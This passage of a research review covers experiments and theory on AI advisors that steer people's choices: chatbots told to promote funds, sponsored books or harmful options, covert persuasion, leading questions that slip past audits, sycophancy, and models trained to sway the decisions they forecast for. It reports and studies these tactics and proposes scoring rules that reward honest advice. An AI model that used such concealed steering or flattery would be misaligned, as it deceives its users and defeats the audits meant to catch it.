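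Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Small differences between models' scores mean little, because with only 92 pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

A reader on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave people and models too few resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the reader believed that the models could not search the web. More time would probably reduce the misreadings, but a developer with hundreds of recommendations to assess may not have even ten minutes for each.

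An AI judge may also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5% of those they considered unsound. A stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it identified to 56%, but lowered the share of sound ones to 74%.

*rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to propose inexpensive experiments based on a new paper and found that they were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.

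Differences in accuracy of this size strongly affect an advisor's influence. In the release example, a private test that was right 80% of the time nearly eliminated the reviewer's influence, while one that was right 60% of the time reduced it only slightly. If agreement with other experts were a fair measure of accuracy, an expert judging the clearest proposals would be nearly as good as the 80% test, and the best AI judge would be about as good as the 60% one. On proposals where experts agree only 53% of the time, their own judgment would hardly limit the advisor's influence.

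## Measuring how far people are steered in practice

People often don't know an advisor's policy or don't reason correctly from it, so the limits calculated so far may not hold for them. A useful measure of how far advice steers people compares what they chose with what they would have chosen if they had known the advisor's incentives and drawn the right conclusions from its advice. Counting changed decisions isn't enough, because good advice changes decisions too.

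### A benchmark for using advice well

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) compare three average payoffs in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. R_none is what a rational person gets without advice, R_best is what a rational person gets by making the best use of the information in the advice, and R_actual is what people get after reading the advice. The information is worth R_best − R_none. If people get less than R_best, Cheng and colleagues call the problem "rhetorical misalignment", because the wording has led people to waste some of the information.

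This research is concerned with an AI model that phrases things badly, perhaps by accident. If the advisor has aims of its own, the rational person in the benchmark must also know how the advisor chooses what to recommend.

The benchmark isolates the harm that depends on people's mistakes, as two of the reviewer's policies show. Under the one-in-five policy, a developer who follows the advice gets exactly R_best, so there is no shortfall despite the 140 bad releases. If the reviewer passes 60% of unready components, R_best is 0, and a developer who thinks the reviewer is honest falls 0.12 short. The gap between R_best and the 0.3 that the developer would get with full information measures the steering that even a perfect reasoner would accept.

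### Separating wording from information

Cheng and colleagues asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing exam. The participants then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged over the models, people changed their answer 27.6% of the time, and in 2.8% of cases they went from a right answer to a wrong one. When they explained their changes, the most common theme was deference to the AI as an expert, which appeared in 59% of the coded explanations.

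These results can't separate the effects of wording and information, because each model chose both. Some people may also have changed their answers just because they reconsidered them, which can't be ruled out without a comparison group that reconsidered without an AI analysis. In 32 cases, people switched to the right answer after reading an analysis that recommended a wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues held the information constant by giving every model the same list of neutrally worded claims to write up. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played two readers of each text, one who followed Bayes' rule and one who was prone to common biases. The two readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 had written the text and on 14.6% when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had. When the models could also choose their own facts, disagreement over GPT-5.1's text rose to 9.9%. For a strong model, the choice of facts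 seems to matter more than the phrasing.

However, the separation wasn't complete. If every text had contained the same facts, the rational reader should have scored about the same with all of them, but its accuracy ranged from 75% to 94%. The weaker models probably lost or garbled some of the claims. The simulated readers are also a rough stand-in for people, and even the "rational" one showed signs of overconfidence in 47% of cases.

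### A chatbot that promotes a fund at random

An experiment can avoid having to separate the effect of information from the effect of wording by using a recommendation that contains no useful information. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) did this with a choice between two investment funds.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods and decided how much of it, x, to invest every time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. After fees, each period's investment therefore counted as

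(x − 2) × 0.91 in fund A, or (x − 6) × 0.97 in fund B,

before any growth in the index. Fund A is better when x is 66 or less, and fund B is better when x is 67 or more. This holds however the index moves, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini knew the fees and the investor's x. It was in much the same position as the AI reviewer, because it could work out the answer. When the researchers simply asked it for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, though, a random draw decided which fund it would promote, so it was as likely to promote fund A when A was worse as when A was better:

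P(promotes A | A better) = P(promotes A | B better) = 1/2

By Bayes' rule, hearing the chatbot promote A multiplies the odds that A is better by ½ ÷ ½ = 1, so the odds don't change. An investor who knew about the draw should have given the recommendation itself no weight. They could still have learned something from the chatbot's arguments, for example by checking its arithmetic. But that should lead to more correct choices whichever fund the chatbot promotes, so if people choose correctly less often than they would without advice, it is a sign that they trusted the chatbot too much.

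About 3,700 people took part, of whom 2,300 were investors choosing funds and the rest played human advisors or banks. The human advisors also had a randomly assigned fund to promote and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 64% | 64% | 0 |
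| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Lay human advisor | 80% | 49% | 31 |
| Professional financial advisor | 82% | 38% | 44 |

The neutral chatbot reduced the share of investors choosing the better fund by 29 percentage points, or 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen it. If developers in the release example were just as easy to move, a reviewer that always recommended release would lead them to release 460 of every 1,000 components. Of these, 322 would be unready, and the developers' average payoff would be −0.18. A developer who knew that the reviewer always recommended release would release none of the components.

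Taking both directions together, investors with the neutral chatbot chose correctly about 61% of the time, slightly less often than those without advice. Listening to an advisor could therefore leave these investors worse off on average, which can't happen to a rational person. If investors had responded the same way, the chatbot would have had to promote the better fund in more than about 55% of cases to help them.

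Chatbot advice also misled investors who seemed competent. Among those for whom fund B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. That group was more financially literate, but it may also have been lucky. Among investors for whom A was better, 72% chose B without advice, which suggests that many people in both groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. The chatbot may have led some of the first group to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer. Good advice helped the people for whom this rule gave the wrong answer, raising their share of correct choices from 28% to more than 74% with the neutral chatbot and over 85% with the bank's, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*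 (2026).

The stakes were small, because choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence if the index grew at its average rate. Many investors may therefore not have thought it worth checking the chatbot's arithmetic. However, *The Illusion of Choice* found a similarly large effect with a different kind of manipulation, which combined poisoned source documents with instructions to reframe the evidence. In a task with known right answers, this cut people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents that made the decisions for people fell by up to 28 points.

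### Why the AI steered people more than human advisors did

Most investors sent a single message to either kind of advisor, so the chatbot's greater success didn't come from longer conversations. Both kinds based their arguments mainly on the fees and usually gave a clear recommendation. When GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale, the AI averaged 6.2 and the human advisors 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the difference in success from 12 points to 2 in one analysis, but 6 points remained in another that also included measures of writing style.

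GPT-5 mini was both the advisor and the judge, so it may have favoured its own writing, though Greubel and colleagues got similar results with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Even so, a rating of persuasiveness doesn't identify what made the advice persuasive. Investors may also have trusted the AI more just because it was an AI.

The comparison with professionals is less certain than the one with lay advisors. Only 200 investors had a professional advisor, and when the advice promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and AI was too small to distinguish from chance. Greubel and colleagues also tested the different kinds of advice on different days, although they always randomized which fund each advisor promoted.

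### Why disclosing the bank's interest changed nothing

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make people more sceptical, but the results for the two chatbots were statistically indistinguishable.

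One reason may be that the disclosure told investors only that the bank wanted something, which gave them no specific bias to correct for. They couldn't adjust the advice the way a developer can subtract 0.12 from a reviewer's estimates after learning that the reviewer adds 0.12 to each one. They could only trust the chatbot less, and even a large loss of trust may not change which choice is best.

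To see this, suppose the chatbot is honest and correct with alignment probability λ, and otherwise promotes a fund at random. The investor's own judgment is right with probability c, and the chatbot recommends the other fund. The investor's own choice is right with a weight of c(1 − λ) ÷ 2, and the chatbot's is right with a weight of (1 − c)(1 + λ) ÷ 2. Following the chatbot is therefore the better choice whenever

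λ > 2c − 1.

Without advice, the average investor was right 64% of the time, so they should follow the chatbot if they think it is at least 27% likely to be honest. If a disclosure cut their trust from 90% to 40%, they should still follow it. Following the chatbot is harder to justify for the people for whom fund B was better. They were right 88% of the time without advice, so they needed to be about 75% sure the chatbot was honest before giving up their own choice, but they may not have known how good that choice was.

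The choices alone can't show whether the disclosure reduced trust too little or not at all. A disclosure that named the promoted fund and explained the random draw would be a much stronger test.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to that test by labelling the promoted products. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software marked a random fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored. Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to whether a book would suit the reader, and people who ignored it would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

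Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading AI models, in one of four versions. In one version, the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them. One of these three added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and another told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

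| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 41% | 10% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

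Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had a goal. The five models produced similar results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one company's product. Labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave the share at about 49%, far above 20%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't take it into account when they read the chatbot's arguments.

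Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The covert chatbot raised sponsored choices by 18 points over the search page, compared with 39 for the open one. To avoid notice, the models praised sponsored books less lavishly and described the alternatives more fully.

The tactics that best predicted success made other books look worse. In the ordinary persuasion version, models often attached warnings to unsponsored books or gave them short, flat descriptions. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. The models behaved much like the advisor in the theory, which steers by choosing what to reveal. But because the models chose their own tactics in response to each reader, the experiment can't prove that these tactics caused the choices.

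Readers may not have lost much by following the chatbot, since all the books in a set of results were reasonable matches for the request and a sponsored one may have been nearly as good. After choosing, readers could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The test is weak because it compares the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the reader would have chosen otherwise. When the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions and by 1 point on the search page.

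### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

An advisor with a hidden goal may not need psychological tricks to achieve it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, and *PNAS* published the experiment in September 2026. Participants considered hypothetical problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three worse ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an AI advisor.

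One advisor tried to help. A second had a hidden goal, and its prompt assigned 100 points if the user settled on a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and 0 for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the emotional problems, 42% of people with either manipulative advisor switched to a harmful option, compared with 13% of those with the helpful one. In the financial problems, about 60% switched with either manipulative advisor. For the helpful advisor, the 2025 version reports 28% in its results but 36% in its abstract. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the largest shifts in the *PNAS* version were 38 points for financial problems and 20 for emotional ones.

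No group decided without advice, so these gaps combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. They resemble the 53-point gap between the fund chatbot's two directions more than its 29-point effect when it promoted the worse fund. The choices were also hypothetical. Each advisor had the participant's personality profile and talked with that person for at least ten turns, which may have made it more effective than an ordinary chatbot.

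The list of strategies didn't reliably add to the effect, but it made people more suspicious. In the financial problems, 29% of people with the strategic advisor mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose advisor had only the goal. Most people still found their advisor helpful (79% with the strategic advisor and 87% with the goal-only one). The fund investors reacted similarly. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have trouble spotting an advisor that misled its customers.

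A much larger project also separated how often an AI system uses manipulative tactics from how often it succeeds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For a second group, they gave it the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

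In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but the version with the instructions was not significantly more successful than the other.

The other topics gave mixed results. For investments, the manipulative instructions made the model better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but not at reversing one. For supplements, they made it better at reversing people's preferences. Without those instructions, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. People in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not apply in another. The cards were one-sided too, so these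 comparisons measure what a conversation adds to slanted information, not the full effect of the slant.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people about everyday problems. They similarly found that none of the scores from four published methods for detecting manipulation tracked how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

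A developer who screened an AI reviewer's messages for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss most of its influence. The most successful tactics in the book experiment were caveats and dull descriptions, which careful, honest advisors also use. These tactics mislead when the advisor applies them unevenly, and nobody can judge that from a single message.

### Advice that left donations unchanged

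AI advice doesn't always move people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed how much to donate with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and others decided alone.

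The average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet people rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Trust in an advisor, like satisfaction with it, is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

The most likely reason the results differ from those of the other experiments is that this AI had nothing to promote. Its instructions included a description of the decision and a request to stay on topic. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. In the fund experiment, the large effects appeared when Greubel and colleagues compared chatbots that pushed in opposite directions. If they had reported only the average over both directions, the neutral chatbot would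 have seemed to change the share of correct choices by only 3 points.

The AI also adapted to the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it recommended far less, and in 87% of cases it endorsed what the participant was already planning, compared with 47% for human advisors. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses such an advisor in theory. People who expect it to tell them what they want to hear can discount the flattery, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. People who don't expect flattery mistake agreement for information. Such an advisor would mostly leave people's decisions unchanged, as happened with the donations.

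The decision was also different. An investor choosing between two funds doesn't know the right answer and has reason to think the chatbot might, whereas someone deciding how generous to be mostly consults their own values, which an advisor doesn't know better than they do. Participants who received advice had also stated a preliminary amount before getting it, which strongly predicted their final decision. Stating it may have made them less willing to change.

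Another possibility is that AI advice changes what people say more than what they do. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, the AI changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether people gave up part of their bonus for the cause. In the supplement studies, beliefs changed but neither measure of behaviour did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI did affect how people used their bonus in the investment studies, and the fund investors were choosing with real money, though only pennies.

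The donation experiment may also have been too small to detect a real effect. With about 140 people in each group, the AI could plausibly have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1. Individual changes could also have cancelled out in the average. The result is good evidence that a neutral AI advisor doesn't greatly change generosity on average, but it offers little reassurance about an advisor that favours a particular decision.

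### Models with a sponsor

In every experiment where an AI strongly steered people, the researchers had told it what to promote. These experiments don't show whether a model would favour a sponsor after a milder hint. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how models handle conflicts between users' and advertisers' interests. Greubel and colleagues summarise the results as showing that commercial incentives can lead models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict.

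*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) examines a less visible method, in which the AI steers a recommendation by choosing what to ask the customer. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but its rival is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A customer who cares most about the third feature, but more about comfort than battery life, truthfully answers "comfort". A separate program that knows nothing about the sponsor then recommends the sponsored pair based on that answer. On Li's scale, the sponsored pair has a value of 0.53 to the customer, compared with 0.76 for the rival.

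Li tested this on 40 simulated shopping decisions. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to remain helpful, changed nothing. But when Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve decisions got worse and none improved. The customers were computer programs with fixed preferences, so the test shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on people, who might bring up the rival's strength themselves.

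An audit of the final recommendation can easily miss this kind of steering. Another AI model checked 20 of the steered conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the customer's answers. When it assessed whether the question had covered the important differences, it flagged all 20.

The same method could work in the release decision if the developer let the reviewer weigh the risks. Suppose the reviewer asks whether a missed deadline would be worse than a cosmetic fault, and the developer truthfully says yes. The reviewer takes this to mean that a bad release loses no more than a good one gains, so it recommends release whenever the component is at least 50% likely to be ready. It never asks about corrupted customer data, a risk that would raise the loss from a bad release to 4 and the threshold for recommending release to 80%. If the reviewer also follows the 3/7 policy,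 the developer averages −0.9 instead of breaking even.

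## Rewarding the advisor for honest recommendations

In many of the experiments above, researchers told an AI reviewer what to promote. A developer can instead train or pay the reviewer to give honest advice. The reward has to satisfy the truth-telling constraint, which means that the reviewer never gains by misreporting what it knows. This is harder than rewarding accurate forecasts, because advice affects which forecasts anyone can check.

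### Scoring forecasts that nobody acts on

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by misstating their real probability, and strictly proper if misstating it always lowers their expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a proper rule can still be useless, since paying $5 for any forecast is proper.

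The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. In one common version, a forecast f of a yes-or-no event earns −(1 − f)² if the event happens and −f² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to earn

−q(1 − f)² − (1 − q)f² = −q(1 − q) − (f − q)².

The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when f = q. A reviewer that believes a component has a 0.6 chance of being ready earns −0.24 on average by saying 0.6 and −0.33 by saying 0.9.

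The Brier score, unlike a calibration test, also rewards precision. Of the calibrated forecasts described earlier, giving every component a 30% chance of being ready scores −0.21 on average, while giving 600 of the 1,000 components a 50% chance and the rest 0% scores −0.15. A reviewer that states exactly which components are ready gets 0, the highest possible score.

### Why the same score fails for advice

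Suppose the developer has two ways of repairing a faulty component and time to try only one. Repair A works with probability 0.6 and repair B with probability 0.1. Only the reviewer knows these figures. The developer tries whichever repair the reviewer rates higher, then uses the Brier score to grade the reviewer's forecast for that repair.

If the reviewer is honest, the developer tries A and the reviewer earns −0.24 on average. If the reviewer instead says A has a 5% chance of working, the developer tries B and the reviewer earns −0.09 on average. The lie cuts the chance of a working repair from 60% to 10%, but the reviewer isn't penalized for it because nobody finds out whether A would have worked.

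The reviewer had no stake in either repair until the developer introduced the Brier score. If a repair has probability q of working, an honest forecast scores −q(1 − q) on average, which is lowest when q is 0.5 and highest when q is near 0 or 1. The reviewer therefore has a reason to favour the repair with the more predictable result, even if that repair is sure to fail, because an honest forecast of the failure would get a perfect score.

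Similar problems arise when a developer pays experts for improving on an existing forecast. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for the correction.

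### Giving the advisor a share of the result

One repair is to use a score that rises with the chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss a rule devised by Othman and Sandholm for a decision maker who always picks the option most likely to succeed. If the reviewer reports probability p for the option the developer picks, it earns 2p − p² when that option succeeds and −p² when it fails. With a true probability of q, it expects

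2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The reviewer still does best to report p = q for that option, but it now earns q² by reporting honestly, which is higher for a better option. The reviewer earns 0.36 from honestly advising the developer to try A and at most 0.01 from any report that leads the developer to try B.

The rule gives the reviewer no reason to be honest about the rejected option. The reviewer could put B's chance at 0 or 0.5 and still earn 0.36. This is harmless if the developer only wants to choose well, but it matters if A fails and they have to decide whether B is worth trying.

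*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every rule that keeps recommendations honest amounts to giving or selling shares in the decision maker's result to the expert. With the rule above, reporting p is like buying 2p shares for a total of p², where each share pays 1 if the repair works. Each extra share costs more than the last, so the reviewer buys until the price of the next share equals its expected payout, which is the chance of success. The number of shares bought therefore reveals that chance. Giving the reviewer 10% of the result would also produce an honest recommendation, since the reviewer would expect to earn 0.06 from A and 0.01 from B, but it would not reveal the probability.

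The only thing these rules can reward the expert for revealing about the recommended action is how good its result will be on average. Suppose one release is certain to gain the developer 0.4, while another gains 1 with probability 0.7 and loses 1 with probability 0.3, so both are worth 0.4 on average. A rule that gave the reviewer an extra reward for describing the risk correctly would give the reviewer a reason to recommend actions whose risks were easy to describe. To keep the recommendation honest, the average reward has to be the same for both descriptions. Because the rule cannot separately reward an honest warning, a developer who particularly fears corrupted data has to include that fear when measuring the result.

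An exception is evidence that the developer will see regardless of what they decide. For example, if the developer is about to run their own test, they can score the reviewer's prediction of the result with an ordinary Brier score, because the recommendation cannot change that result.

With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result generally rules out letting any of them profit from a bad outcome, as a short-seller does when a share price falls. It also rules out paying them according to how much their reports change the developer's mind.

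Paying an advisor a share of the result requires a good measure of that result. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that people often cannot specify what they value, and that an action might change their values or their ability to report honestly. For example, a reviewer that earned a share of users' ratings would gain from a release that inflated those ratings.

The expert must also have no other interest in the decision. In the original release example, the reviewer gains 1 from every release, and the developer loses 1 when the component isn't ready. If the reviewer also receives a share s of the developer's result, it gains 1 − s from an unready release, so it has a reason to lie unless it bears the developer's entire loss (s ≥ 1).

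### Trying options at random

A developer who wants honest forecasts about every option must be willing to try every option. In Chen and Kash's method, the developer announces how the forecasts will determine each option's chance of being tried, draws one option at random according to those chances, and divides the reviewer's score by the chance that option had of being drawn.

Suppose the developer tries the higher-rated repair 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest reviewer expects

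0.9 × (−0.24 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.09 ÷ 0.1) = −0.33.

The probabilities cancel out, so the reviewer earns as much on average as if the developer had tried both repairs. Putting A's chance at 0.05 no longer prevents the forecast from being tested, and it lowers the reviewer's average to −0.63.

This honesty requires the developer to sometimes try the worse repair. The developer can try it less often, but the scores on those occasions then become very large. The last column of the table gives the reviewer's score when it honestly gives B a 10% chance of working, the developer happens to try B, and B works.

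| Chance of trying the lower-rated repair | Developer's success rate | Reviewer's score if B works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | −8.1 |
| 1% | 59.5% | −81 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | −810 |

The method assumes that the reviewer aims only to maximize its average score. It also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities exactly and will go through with a bad option when the draw selects it. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this if an option were bad enough, and points out that very small probabilities would require huge amounts of training data. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) nevertheless uses the method in machine learning, to score the reports of several agents.

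Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts about all the options can earn strictly more than any other forecasts only if the developer's choice is partly random. A developer who is unwilling to choose at random can still get an honest recommendation from a single expert by giving that expert a share in the outcome.

### Compensating an advisor with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) is about experts who care what the decision maker does. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor books it.

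The solution is to cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision and then add a proper score. In the release decision, the reviewer gains 1 from a release, so the developer could also give it 1 after deciding to hold a component back, plus a Brier score for its forecast in either case. Without the compensation, the reviewer could forecast a 50% chance that an unready component is ready, losing 0.25 in score but gaining 1 from the release. With the compensation, it earns 1 for an honest forecast of 0% and 0.75 for a forecast of 50%.

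If the payments were real money, the developer would overpay. They would hold back 70% of components and so pay 0.7 on average for information worth at most 0.3. They could instead charge the reviewer 1 for each release, but a human expert might then refuse to take part. When the reviewer is an AI system in training, the payments are only numbers, so their size matters less.

Compensation requires the developer to know how much the advisor gains from each decision. Suppose the developer thinks a release is worth 1 to the reviewer when it is really worth 1.1, and multiplies the Brier score by 10. A reviewer that believes a component is ready with probability q, where q is below 0.5, gains 0.1 by raising its forecast to 0.5 and getting a release. It loses 10 × (0.5 − q)² in score, so it lies only when q is between 0.4 and 0.5. The developer then loses at most 0.2 on average from any one of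 these lies. Without multiplying the score, the reviewer would lie whenever q was between about 0.18 and 0.5, and the developer could lose as much as 0.63 from one lie.

Boutilier proves general limits of this kind on how much the advisor can gain by lying, how far it will stray from its true forecast, and how much the decision maker can lose as a result. The score needs to penalize errors heavily only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

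His method also assumes that the decision maker eventually learns the truth no matter what they decide. The mayor will find out whether it rained even if the ceremony is held indoors, but a developer who holds a component back may never learn whether it was ready unless they keep testing it.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

In Hudson's solution, two AI systems forecast the outcome of every option. The developer chooses an option, and each system earns its own accuracy score minus the other's, so their rewards always add up to zero. The method doesn't require random choices or a numerical measure of the developer's result.

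Suppose two reviewers advise on the repairs, and the developer uses the more favourable forecast for each one. If both are honest, the developer tries A and each reviewer earns 0. If one puts A's chance at 0.05 while the other honestly says 0.6, the developer still tries A, and the dishonest reviewer loses about 0.30 to the other. If both say 0.05, the developer tries B and each earns 0, but either could gain about 0.30 by telling the truth about A. Neither reviewer gains by steering the developer to a more predictable repair, because that raises both accuracy scores equally.

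A reviewer would also lose by exaggerating B's chance. Reporting 0.7 could get the developer to try B, but the reviewer would lose 0.36 to an honest rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the developer chooses their preferred option and both reviewers report honestly on that option. Hudson also proves that no other type of scoring rule can achieve this without ranking outcomes from good to bad.

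As with shares, the basic version only weakly encourages honesty about options the developer rejects. Adding some randomness makes the incentive strict for options that have a chance of being chosen. The developer can leave out any option they would never accept, whereas Chen and Kash's method requires them to give even a disastrous option some chance.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same true probabilities and care only about their scores. Zero-sum scoring removes the conflict of interest that the score creates, but not one that the advisor already had. For example, a reviewer that gained 1 from a release would still be willing to lose 0.25 to its rival by giving an unready component a 50% chance of being ready.

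Hudson also trained small models to predict the results of eight possible actions in a simulated environment. With an ordinary accuracy objective, the models' predictions became more accurate for the actions the simulated decision maker chose but less accurate for actions in general, because the models had learned to influence the choice. The decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, predictions became more accurate both for chosen actions and for actions in general, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

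In these experiments, one model produced both forecasts, with a random part of its network switched off each time to make them differ. The forecasts therefore drew on much the same information, and Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information for future work. The simulation is also far simpler than giving advice to people.

### Rewarding approval

Many AI systems learn partly from people's approval of their answers, which they can earn by agreeing with the user. Researchers call the tendency to do this sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, summarise evidence that people who compare answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with the user, and that models trained on users' reactions learn to exploit this preference. They also cite OpenAI, which withdrew a sycophantic model update and attributed the problem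 partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model such an advisor in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. Their AI knows more than the person it advises. It aims both to be accurate and to make the person believe they are well off, so it slants its advice towards what the person would like to be true. Even people who discount the flattery learn less from such an advisor.

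The one-in-five policy from the release decision shows why. Suppose the reviewer passes those unready components to please a hopeful developer. Even a developer who knows this can't tell which components they are, and averages 0.16 instead of 0.3.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people get more informative advice with less political slant. People who are more alert to flattery interpret advice better, but their alertness can also make the advice worse. Distortion in the advice does the most harm when people's hopes and beliefs differ, as with a developer who wants to release a component but doubts that it is ready. The distortion is milder when the two agree, contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers.

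Under the model, researchers can also estimate how much the AI's advice depends on the facts, even if they cannot change the facts, by varying what users say they want separately from what users say they believe. For example, a developer could ask about the same component several times, sometimes mentioning a deadline and sometimes a suspicion that the component is faulty.

### What sycophantic advice did to decisions

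*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they already meant to do. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others alone.

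The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the choices to move apart.

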